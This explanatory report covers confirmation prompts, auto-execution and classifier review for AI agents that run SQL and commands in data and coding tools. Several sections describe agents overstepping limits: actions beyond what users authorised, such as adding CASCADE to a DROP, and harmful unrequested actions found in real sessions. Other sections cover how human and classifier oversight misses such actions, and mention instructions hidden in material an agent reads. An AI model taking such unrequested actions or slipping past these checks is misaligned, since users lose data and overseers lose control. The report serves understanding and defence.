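# Human Confirmation and Auto-Execution of AI-Generated Actions in Data Tools, and What a Final Answer Promises

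## What changes when an AI agent's statement runs without confirmation

Companies keep their orders, payments and customer records in databases. For decades, anyone with a question about those records had to know a query language or find a colleague who did. Many data tools, the programs people use to query, chart and edit a database, now include an AI agent that accepts questions in plain English. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a query, and reads the result to decide what to do next. The code it writes for the database is called a statement, and it has no effect until something runs it.

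A setting in the tool determines whether the agent's statement needs confirmation. Under confirmation, which engineers also call keeping a human in the loop, the statement waits until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Under auto-execute, it runs without prior approval, and the user may see nothing until the final answer, the message with which the agent ends its loop and reports a result. One commercial workbench offers this choice as a checkbox, "Auto-execute query and provide complete analysis". Its help page, *AI Complete Automation Workflow*, tells users to untick the box if they want to review the SQL before it runs.

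### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a shop has two orders. Order 1 is worth £100 and went out in two shipments, both in October. Order 2 is worth £50 and went out in one. The database holds this in two tables.

**orders**

| order_id | amount (£) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

**shipments**

| shipment_id | order_id | shipped_on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 2026-10-03 |
| 12 | 1 | 2026-10-17 |
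| 13 | 2 | 2026-10-21 |

Most business databases take instructions in SQL, and the first word of an SQL statement usually shows whether it reads or writes. SELECT begins a read statement, which returns data without changing the tables. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE begin write statements, which add, change or remove rows. Other write statements change the structure of the database, for example by deleting a whole table.

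The user asks for revenue from orders shipped in October. The figures are in the database and the model has never seen them, so the agent first looks up which tables and columns exist. Then it writes this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE shipments.shipped_on BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31';
```

The JOIN line pairs rows from the two tables when their order numbers match. The WHERE line keeps the pairs with an October shipping date, and SUM adds up their amounts.

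When a tool requires confirmation, the user has a query but no figure at this point, because nothing has run. The controls vary by tool. According to AWS's *Generate SQL with the Data Agent*, the agent puts the SQL into a cell of the user's notebook, where the user can accept it, reject it, or accept and run it. According to DBeaver's *AI command*, the DBeaver database client opens a dialog that warns about the type of query but shows the SQL only when the user clicks "Show Query". A hurried user can therefore press "Yes" without seeing the SQL.

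Under auto-execute, the query runs immediately. The database returns a single number, 250, and the agent writes, "Revenue from orders shipped in October was £250." Many tools make the SQL available behind a tab or link, but the user asked for the sentence and will probably paste that into an email.

When confirmation is required, the user has to judge the code before any result exists, whereas with auto-execute they see a result and have to look for the code if they want to review it.

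### Where the pause sits in the loop

Anthropic describes the loop for developers who build agents on its Claude models. The model evaluates the current state and responds with text, tool requests, or both. The surrounding software runs each requested tool and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool, and that response is the final answer. A confirmation prompt belongs after the model requests a tool and before the software runs it. Developers can also put their own code there to intercept, modify or block the request.

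The October question takes three passes through this loop: one to look up the tables, one to run the query, and a final one that produces only text. Anthropic's worked example of a coding agent takes four. In the third, the agent edits a faulty file and re-runs the tests, and in the fourth it reports that the bug is fixed. Developers can cap the number of tool-using turns, and a cap of two would have stopped that run before the edit.

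A loop can therefore end for reasons that have little to do with success. GitHub distinguishes two signals in its command-line coding agent. The first, which GitHub calls mechanical, fires whenever the loop ends. The second means that the model considers the task complete, and in ordinary chat the model may never send it. Neither signal involves a person or program checking whether £250 is what the user wanted to know.

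*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the ways people control agents, counts approval at run time as the only category that pauses the agent so a person can decide. Other safeguards act before or after a run, or restrict the agent without stopping it. The survey found run-time approval in 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins. Some of these let the user edit an action before approving it, so the shop's analyst could correct a date in the WHERE line and then run the query. Others ask the user to approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. AWS's data agent proposes such a plan for complex tasks. For the October question, the plan might read "match orders to shipments, keep October, add up the amounts". A user who approves that has approved a description of the query, which is easier to read than the SQL but leaves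 out more detail.

### The two checks that disappear

When a statement waits for confirmation, a person can check what it will do to the database and whether it answers the question. Auto-execute removes the opportunity for both checks, which are worth distinguishing because they require different knowledge.

The effect on the database is usually the easier one to judge. The October query begins with SELECT, so it will leave both tables unchanged. Had the agent written `DELETE FROM shipments WHERE order_id = 2`, most readers would have paused at the first word. Software can do much of this sorting without a person. DBeaver's *AI Assistant settings*, for example, has one control for SELECT queries and another for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. Reads do not destroy anything, but a large one can slow a shared database or run up a bill, and a careless one can show confidential rows to someone who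 should not have them.

A query's keywords don't show whether it answers the user's question. The user asked for "revenue from orders shipped in October", which doesn't specify whether to include tax or whether to count an order if half of it left in October and the rest in November. The agent decided these points when it chose columns and conditions, and the user may not know there was anything to decide. Checking those decisions takes both the ability to read the query and knowledge of what the shop means by revenue, and these often belong to different people.

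The checks also stop being useful at different times. Checking the effect of a write statement is most useful before it runs, because afterwards the rows have changed and somebody has to restore them. With a read statement, the user can check the SQL a minute later without losing anything, provided nobody has acted on the £250 in the meantime. Auto-executing reads therefore still allows the second check, but the tool no longer prompts the user to make it.

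### Permissions and confirmation

Confirmation is different from permission, though the two are easy to confuse. An administrator grants privileges to each database account, so one account may be able to read the orders table while another can also change it. The agent connects through an account and is bound by its limits. If the account can only read, the database will refuse a DELETE even when the user has approved it. If the account has full privileges, a confirmation prompt may be the only safeguard against a mistaken DELETE on the shipments table.

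Makers of coding agents separate what an agent can do from when it must ask more explicitly than most makers of data tools do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls for the coding agent Codex. The sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent's commands run, determines which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can combine a read-only sandbox with frequent prompts, or remove both the sandbox and the prompts, which OpenAI calls full access. The default for local work is between these two. Codex edits files and runs routine commands freely inside the project folder, but asks before it goes outside. OpenAI's stated reason is approval fatigue, since a firm boundary spares the user a prompt for every low-risk command.

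*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, reduces any such system to what the agent can touch and when it has to ask for permission. It lists the belief that an agent is safer the more often it asks as a common misunderstanding.

A data tool can copy the coding agents' arrangement by giving the agent a read-only account and letting it run whatever that account allows. This is a strong defence against damage, even when nobody is paying attention. It doesn't help with the October question, because the revenue query is a read that any sensible permission scheme would allow, and it can still return the wrong figure. Permissions can therefore replace much of the check on what a statement does to the database, but not the check on whether it answers the question.

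### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how human operators and computers share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. A ten-level scale for grading how work is divided between people and machines goes back to their report and is still in use. The table gives the levels as they appear in *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and pairs each with a counterpart for the October question.

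| Level | What the system does | The October question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | An analyst writes the query by hand |
| 2–3 | Offers all the alternatives, or narrows them to a few | The tool lists several possible queries |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The tool writes one query, and the user copies it into an editor and runs it |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves | The tool runs the query when the user clicks "Yes" |
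| 6 | Acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time | The tool shows the query, counts down and runs it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | The tool runs the query and reports £250 |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the user only on request or when the system judges it necessary | The tool updates a revenue figure in the background |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | The figure feeds straight into another system |

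Asking for confirmation is level 5. A stop button on a running query is close to level 6, although a query over three shipments finishes before anyone could press it. Auto-execute looks like level 7 for the result, because the final answer includes the figure. But the answer need not mention the join or the date filter, and a user who wants those has to ask or click, so the tool is closer to level 8 for the statement.

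The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative, which is level 4, one step below confirmation. The FAA wrote this for aviation systems, and few revenue queries need such caution, but the advice makes more sense for a DELETE on a live database. If the tool only suggests the statement, the user has to copy it into an editor, where they can read it in full and first run a SELECT with the same conditions to see which rows it would delete.

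A single ladder of automation levels fits data work imperfectly because it treats "acting" as one thing. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, each of which can have its own level. On an undersea arm, the action is the arm moving. When a data agent runs a SELECT, it is acquiring and analysing information, and the decision that matters comes later, when a manager reads £250 and orders more stock. Auto-executing reads heavily automates the first two functions and leaves the decision with a person, who depends on analysis that nobody has examined. When the agent runs an UPDATE, it also carries out the action.

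Newer scales for AI agents describe the same range by what the user still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver only deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions, while the observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. A tool that runs reads freely and asks about writes makes its user an approver. A tool that asks about every statement has less autonomy, and a chat tool on auto-execute is slightly below the top level because its user can still object and ask again. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The October example supports this, since the model, tables and query are identical under both settings.

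*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels for data agents from L0, where people do everything by hand, to L5, where people are unnecessary. At L1 the agent suggests queries, and people remain fully responsible for running and verifying them. At L2 it works with the database directly and runs procedures itself, inside a workflow that people have designed. The confirmation setting does not exactly match the step from L1 to L2, because an agent that waits for a click and then reads the returned rows is already interacting with the database, which an L1 agent never does. Losing verification may matter more here than in ordinary chat because, as Luo and colleagues point out, data agents often work inside longer pipelines, where an error can spread unnoticed into later results.

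A tool can also operate at more than one level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which aligns its own five levels with Sheridan and Verplank's scale, lets the same AI system have a different level for each task, depending on the authority the task requires. DBeaver's defaults work this way. The October query would run immediately, at level 7, but if the user then asked the same agent to delete order 2, the tool would drop to level 5 and wait for a click.

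## How data tools decide which statements to run without asking

A tool that runs the October query immediately but holds back a deletion needs a way to stop the agent mid-task and a procedure for deciding when to stop it. The stopping mechanism is fairly standard, but the procedure varies widely between products, and several vendors changed theirs during 2026.

### How the agent pauses and resumes

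LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building agents, supplies the pause as a component that developers add to their own agent. The developer lists the tools that need review. Suppose the shop's user asks the agent to delete the shipment for order 2, and the list includes the tool that executes SQL. The pause then goes like this:

1. The model responds with a request to run `DELETE FROM shipments WHERE order_id = 2`.
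2. Before running anything, the framework compares the request with the developer's list and finds that the SQL tool needs review.
3. It saves the agent's state, including the conversation so far and the pending request, and halts the loop.
4. The interface shows the statement to the user, who approves, edits or rejects it.
5. The framework reloads the state and acts on the decision. It runs an approved or edited statement. If the user rejected the statement, the model receives the user's feedback in place of a result. The loop then continues.

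The framework has saved the state, so the user doesn't have to answer straight away. If the state is stored in a database, as LangChain recommends for production, an agent that stopped on Friday can resume on Monday.

After an edit, the framework notes in the result it returns to the model that a person replaced the model's request. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to reevaluate its approach and run the tool several times. The framework also offers a fourth decision, "respond", for tools that only ask the user a question. LangChain warns developers not to use it to refuse a statement, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. If a person refused a DELETE this way, the agent could wrongly report that the shipment had been deleted.

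Developers can make the pause depend on the request's contents, for instance by pausing only when the SQL does not begin with SELECT. The framework repeats this test when the agent resumes, so the test has to give the same result both times. If the test requires a pause the first time but not the second, the framework ignores the user's answer and runs the statement, even if the user rejected it.

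The model may also request several actions in one turn. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, each request has its own pause, so a read can go ahead while a file edit and an SQL statement wait. If the interface sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other requests can run but still appear as pending. If the user answers again, those tools run a second time, so an INSERT adds two rows instead of one. A careless implementation of the confirmation step can also run a statement that the user refused.

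### The order of the checks

Few tools pause for everything. The ones that pause selectively draw on the same handful of checks, which fit together as a short algorithm:

1. **Deny rules.** If a rule forbids the statement, refuse it.
2. **Standing approvals.** If the user has already given a lasting permission that covers the statement, run it.
3. **Statement type.** If the statement only reads, run it.
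4. **Classifier review.** If a second AI model judges that the statement fits the user's request, run it. If not, send it back to the agent.
5. **Prompt.** If nothing has settled the matter, show the statement to the user and wait.

Products use different parts of this sequence. DBeaver sorts statements by type and prompts for the risky ones, without a classifier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses nearly the full sequence. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its automatic mode first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else to the classifier. It still prompts the user when a rule requires their approval or when the classifier keeps blocking actions in a session.

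The order matters. If standing approvals came before deny rules, one click on "always allow" could cancel an administrator's prohibition.

A tool that follows this algorithm allows the October query at the third check because the query begins with SELECT. It passes the DELETE on to the classifier or the prompt.

### Deny rules and spoken limits

A deny rule is the firmest of these controls because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that switches off permission prompts and safety checks. Oracle's *Tool Approvals and Tool Data* describes a similar control in DB Navigator, a database tool with an AI assistant. The user or an administrator marks each of the assistant's tools as Approved, Prompted or Blocked. DB Navigator hides blocked tools from the model. Every tool starts as Prompted, which requires confirmation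 before each use.

Users often set limits in the chat instead, such as "don't change the orders table". Claude Code's classifier treats such a message as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. The program does not store the limit as a rule, so the classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check. The limit may be lost when the software condenses older messages to save space in a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Databricks, which sells a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, tells *Genie Code* users to say in their prompt if they want an explanation without any code running. Removing the database account's right to change the orders table is a more dependable way to protect it.

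### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets later actions run without a new prompt. Users usually grant one from a prompt, when they want to get on with their work. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists four buttons in CoCo, the cloud data company's AI agent, that let the user allow a single call, allow the tool for the rest of the session, always allow it on that machine, or reject the call.

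Approvals for SQL are narrower than for most tools. When a user approves a statement in CoCo, the approval covers only the exact text on the screen, and CoCo prompts the user again if the target or arguments change. For example, approving the deletion of order 2's shipment doesn't approve the deletion of order 1's. This makes the approval easy to understand but leads to more prompts, since an agent rarely writes the same statement twice.

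DataGrip, a database editor from JetBrains, has much broader permissions. JetBrains' *AI Tools* (2026) lists four: reading data, changing data, reading the structure of a database, and changing that structure. Turning on a permission removes the confirmation for that action in all databases. A user who turns on "Modify database data" so that an agent can tidy a test database also lets it change the live one without asking, unless the database account lacks permission to make changes.

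Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had created a standing approval for shell commands by June 2026. Many had approved any command that starts Python or Node, which Anthropic regards as equivalent to allowing everything because a program run by either can do almost anything. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Data analysts may behave differently, but "always allow" also spares them interruptions.

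Claude Code's automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one named test command, still apply. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves automatic mode.

### Sorting by statement type

Besides its controls for SELECT and for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, DBeaver has two more, and each of the four has its own default:

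| Statement | Default | What the user can choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Runs immediately | Confirmation |
| INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | Confirmation | Immediate execution, or changes that wait for a manual commit |
| CREATE, DROP, ALTER and other changes to structure | Confirmation | Immediate execution |
| Anything DBeaver cannot classify as valid SQL | Confirmation | Immediate execution |

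The last row includes queries for databases that don't use SQL. DBeaver's default for them is sensible, because a sorter that lets through statements it doesn't recognise would run the most unusual ones without asking. The manual commit in the second row keeps a change provisional until the user makes it permanent. DBeaver warns that with confirmations off and automatic commits on, an AI command can change data immediately.

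CoCo's optional automatic mode uses nearly the same rule. It runs SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE statements without asking and passes other SQL to a classifier. SHOW and DESCRIBE list tables and their columns. Some products don't need to sort statements because their agents can only read data. Databricks gives Genie Agents and Genie One, its chat tools for asking questions about data, read-only access, so neither can write to the tables even if a user asks.

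Sorting is less certain when the agent uses a ready-made tool whose SQL or code is hidden, because the software has to rely on a description of the tool. Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent, relies on read-only labels for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. LangChain calls this a deliberate compromise for a test version. If a tool that writes is mislabeled as read-only, the software treats it as read-only.

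### Classifier review

Sorting statements by type treats every DELETE alike, whether or not the user asked for it. A classifier can distinguish these cases. It is a second AI model that receives the proposed action and the user's request, then decides in the user's place whether the action may run. It is mainly meant to stop overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

The clearest published account of how a data tool makes this decision is for Genie Code, the Databricks agent that writes and runs code. According to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*, the agent's classifier approves read-only queries, edits to the user's own files, writes to tables the user owns, and jobs the user has mentioned. It also approves destructive actions the user explicitly requested, such as dropping a named table. If the shop's user asks Genie Code to delete the shipment for order 2, the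 DELETE can run without a confirmation request.

The classifier blocks destructive changes to data that the user didn't identify and operations more drastic than the request implies. Databricks gives the example of an agent that adds CASCADE to a DROP statement, which extends the deletion to objects that depend on the table. The classifier may also block changes to permissions and production systems, and calls that send data to third parties. The user's wording therefore partly replaces the confirmation prompt. The classifier has much less to judge when the user writes "delete order 2" than when the user writes "remove the test orders", which doesn't specify the rows.

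The information the classifier receives also limits what it can judge. CoCo's classifier compares each action with the user's requests and with earlier actions in the session. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic withholds the results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the classifier directly.

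Because of this protection, the classifier has no access to what the agent found. When a file deletion in Claude Code depends on a value that appeared only in earlier output, the classifier cannot verify the target and blocks the command. A database classifier built the same way would receive the user's request to remove duplicate orders and the agent's proposal to delete order 2, but it could not check whether order 2 was a duplicate.

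When a tool blocks an action, it usually tells the agent before the user. Genie Code receives the reason and may try again with a narrower scope, for example by adding a condition to a DELETE. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent gets only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode include any interruption to the user. Many of the agent's commands never reach the classifier because they are already on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox.

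An agent could keep proposing variations of a blocked action indefinitely, so Claude Code sets a limit. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, automatic mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and automatic mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is present to answer prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

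A classifier can also fail to reach a decision. If CoCo's classifier returns an error or takes too long, the user sees the normal approval prompt. Claude Code denies the action if it cannot interpret the classifier's response or if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. Prompting and denying are both safer than running the statement, though with a prompt the user at least knows that something needs attention.

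Deep Agents Code guards against approvals that arrive after circumstances have changed. Each decision applies only to the conversation, approval mode and exact actions under review. If the user switches to manual approval while the classifier is still working, its decision no longer counts and the tool asks the user for approval.

Vendors advise against treating these safeguards as guarantees. Databricks calls automatic approval "a productivity feature, not a security boundary", and Snowflake warns that its classifier can make mistakes. Anthropic found that its classifier stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but a check that outperforms a tired reviewer can still let some harmful actions through.

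### Changing defaults

Many users never open the settings page, so the default determines how much review most statements get. By default, Databricks once had the user decide whether a statement should run, but it later gave that decision to a classifier. Microsoft's undated page for Databricks on Azure, *Databricks AI assistive features trust and safety*, says that the assistant's agent mode will at first ask for confirmation before it runs code. The user can then confirm once, allow execution for the rest of the conversation, or always allow it. According to Microsoft, the assistant still asked for approval after it became Genie Code, with much the same options.

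Automatic approval became available on 4 June 2026 as an additional mode. Microsoft's release notes (2026) include Databricks' recommendation to keep it off when working with production data, the live data that a business depends on. By late 2026 it had become the default for every chat, and the approval prompt labelled it "Recommended". Databricks still advises keeping it off for production data, sensitive workspaces and shared resources, so new users working on a live database have to change the default to follow the vendor's own advice.

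Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs* states that automatic approval is always on for scheduled jobs and that users cannot review actions before they run. Users can therefore set limits only through the prompt and the account's permissions. For overnight work in CoCo, Snowflake instead recommends keeping the ordinary approval prompts and accepting that the job may stall. To avoid stalls, it suggests running a new automation once while somebody is present to approve the tools it needs. Later runs then use those approvals.

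Coding agents moved in the same direction as Databricks. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made classifier review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but kept any default a user had pinned. In a later version, it extended this to interactive terminal sessions generally and to VS Code sessions. Anthropic made the change because people had fallen into approving prompts by habit. CoCo kept ordinary prompts as its default and offers the classifier as an opt-in preview. Its third mode, Bypass Approvals, runs any SQL without asking, and administrators can disable it across an organisation.

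Jailer, a tool for browsing databases, never runs the SQL that its assistant generates. According to its help page, *AI Assistant*, every query goes into an editor, where the user decides whether to run it. The same applies when the user edits the question above a statement and the assistant rewrites the statement in place. The question stays with the query as a comment, so the user can compare the two. Jailer can also highlight the lines added and removed when the assistant revises a query. This design suits users who can read SQL, but those who can't still have to press a key to run each query and gain little from the pause.

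datasight, which also answers questions about data by writing SQL, places its default check earlier. datasight's *Query confidence toggles* lists three switches. Clarifying questions are on, while SQL approval and plain-English explanations are off. datasight's *Why clarifying questions appear* describes what prompts a question to the user: a period with no stated interval, "top states" with no number, "largest" when several columns could supply the measure, "recent" with no dates, or several possible ways to group the results. The user can answer with one click and needs no SQL.

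Confirmation leaves the checking to someone who can read code. Clarifying questions let someone who knows the business do part of that check by settling what the question means before the agent writes anything. But an ambiguous question may not prompt one. The October question specifies revenue, a month and a single total, so none of the five triggers clearly applies, even though the shop still has to decide what to do with an order that ships in two months. Clarifying questions also can't catch mistakes the agent later makes in writing the query. To catch those, datasight's *Trusting AI-generated results* recommends turning on both SQL approval and explanations, the two switches that are off by default.

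| Tool | Default for SQL the agent writes | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailer | The user runs every statement | No |
| Oracle DB Navigator | Prompts before each use of a tool | Yes |
| Snowflake CoCo | Prompts unless a standing approval applies | Yes |
| DBeaver | Runs SELECT and prompts for everything else | Yes |
| Databricks Genie Code | Runs what a classifier approves | Yes |
| Genie Code in job tasks | Runs what a classifier approves | No |
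| datasight | Runs without SQL approval, but asks about ambiguous requests | Yes |

### When a SELECT is not harmless

Almost every selective tool in the table lets reads through, on the assumption that SELECT only returns data. Many databases allow a SELECT to call a function, which is a stored piece of code with a name. A shop's database might contain one for cancellations:

```sql
SELECT cancel_order(2);
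```

A tool that classifies statements by their first word alone would treat a `SELECT` that calls `cancel_order` as a read. Whether the statement only reads data depends on the code inside `cancel_order`, which may change rows if the database allows functions to do so.

Functions can also connect to systems outside the database. Databricks' *September 2026* (2026) announced general availability for Python functions that can use stored credentials for outside services. It also announced that functions written in Scala can use stored secrets such as passwords. A shared Scala function reads those secrets with its owner's permissions, so its callers need no direct access to them. Databricks' *July 2026* (2026) describes other functions that return a whole table and appear in the FROM clause, where a query normally names its tables. A function that holds credentials could in principle send a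 message or change a record in another system, and the SELECT statement that calls it would look like any other.

A tool can reduce this risk by asking for confirmation before it calls an unfamiliar function, as DBeaver does for SQL it cannot classify. Administrators can also limit which functions the agent's account may call. Even a read-only account may be able to change data if it can call functions that run with another user's permissions.

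The first word of a query also doesn't indicate how much work the database must do to run it. The October query reads five rows, but the same text in a large retailer's database might read years of shipments. Asking for confirmation wouldn't help much, because few users can estimate the work involved by reading the query. A limit in the database is more reliable. In July 2026 Databricks introduced, as a test feature, time limits that administrators can set separately for each SQL warehouse, the computing resource that runs queries. DBeaver's tool for sampling a table returns 10 rows by default and at most 200, but that cap does not apply to queries that the agent writes itself.

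Running queries automatically also raises a privacy problem, because the agent usually needs to see the results to write its answer. In DataGrip, permission to read data includes permission to send the results to the AI agent. Genie Code can send table samples and code output to the model. Databricks limits this to data the user already has permission to see, and says its outside model providers don't store prompts or responses. Even with these safeguards, a user who may look at customers' addresses in a table hasn't necessarily considered whether to send them to an AI model, and a tool that runs every SELECT without asking gives them no chance to decide.

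What the agent reads can also affect what it does next. Snowflake warns that files, web pages and tool outputs may contain instructions aimed at the agent. A database column of customer comments could contain them too. CoCo's classifier reviews actions, so Snowflake recommends that administrators turn on a separate safeguard for the material an agent reads.

### Hidden procedures and outdated approvals

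Stored procedures create a similar problem for write statements. A procedure is a named routine in the database that may contain many statements, and the agent runs it with a single CALL. A user who sees `CALL close_month('2026-10')` in the prompt might have to look up the procedure's code to tell whether it produces a report or deletes October's shipments.

Snowflake makes CALL an exception to standing approvals. CoCo may ask again about a procedure that the user has marked "always allow", because it cannot always determine what the procedure does. DataGrip counts calls to routines under its permission to modify data. Both choices are cautious, but another prompt gives the user no new information about the procedure. A useful prompt would show the procedure's code or list the tables it changes.

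Standing approvals can also outlast the situation in which they made sense. Tying an approval to the exact statement prevents the agent from substituting a different command, but the same text can have different effects on different days:

```sql
DELETE FROM shipments WHERE shipped_on < CURRENT_DATE - 30;
```

This statement deletes nothing from the shop's table on 1 November, because the oldest shipment left on 3 October, but on 25 November it deletes all three shipments. A user who chose "always allow" after the harmless run on 1 November would get no warning before the deletion on 25 November.

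Approvals can also carry over to other projects and people. CoCo saves "always allow" choices between sessions, and its approval mode applies to every chat in every project on the machine. Someone who chooses Bypass Approvals for a disposable copy of a database may still be in that mode when they open the live one. Snowflake recommends switching back as soon as the task ends, and provides a command that clears saved approvals, for example before handing the machine to a colleague. The command does not change the approval mode, so if the machine is still in Bypass Approvals, the colleague will get almost no prompts.

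Narrower approvals avoid some of this without relying on anyone's memory. CoCo's "Allow for session" and Genie Code's "Allow in current chat" expire when the work moves to a new conversation. A data tool could also tie an approval to one database and an expiry date, so that permission to clean up the test copy in November would not apply to the live orders table in December.

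## How many bad actions people stop when asked to approve each one

A confirmation prompt protects the shipments table only if the person reading it rejects the statements that shouldn't run. The catch rate is the share of such statements that a reviewer stops. The available measurements come from coding agents and everyday assistants, not data tools, and they vary widely. Two experiments from August 2026 found human catch rates of 13.6% and 59.6%.

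### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before it made classifier review the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

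Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
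| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and about 5% of those it let through. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but it suggests that a person clicking through prompts would catch few of a classifier's mistakes.

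The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Even early on, they stopped only about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some of the decline could be because the testers who reach a fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to justify a new default for its own product. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose own files were at risk would probably read more carefully. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than most real mistakes.

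The obviousness of the command may also have inflated the classifier's result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real actions that its agent had attempted in employees' sessions. All of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment does not contradict that judgement, because it measured how people typically click, without instructing them to review carefully.

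Readers need the false-alarm rate to interpret a catch rate, because a reviewer who refuses every action will stop all the bad ones. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the August experiment. In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so indiscriminate refusal is unlikely to explain its 89% catch rate.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

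### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its March article gave 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too, so high approval rates alone don't show that people aren't reading the prompts.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the 990 safe ones, or 99% of the total. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones approves 998 or 999 requests. Their approval rates are almost the same, although the second reviewer lets through eight or nine dangerous actions.

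A reviewer can approve most requests and still catch most bad actions. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, and it refuses 90.3% of the artificial cases of overreach that OpenAI built to test it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

A better sign of inattention is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch. Still, it shows that people will refuse when asked about what they want done. An analyst who wouldn't examine a JOIN might well object to a plan that read "count orders with any shipment in October".

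### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of these sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode, where the classifier decides.

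These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. A reader can't rule this out without knowing how often the monitoring flags each kind of session.

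Users also chose their own mode. Automatic mode was still optional, and the people who turned it on may have had different skills or given the agent different work. Manual mode also didn't guarantee that someone read every command. Many users had standing approvals for shell commands, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that never produced a prompt. The comparison provides some evidence about the two settings as people use them, but little about how many bad actions a person stops when asked.

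### Seven uninvited actions in a simulated day

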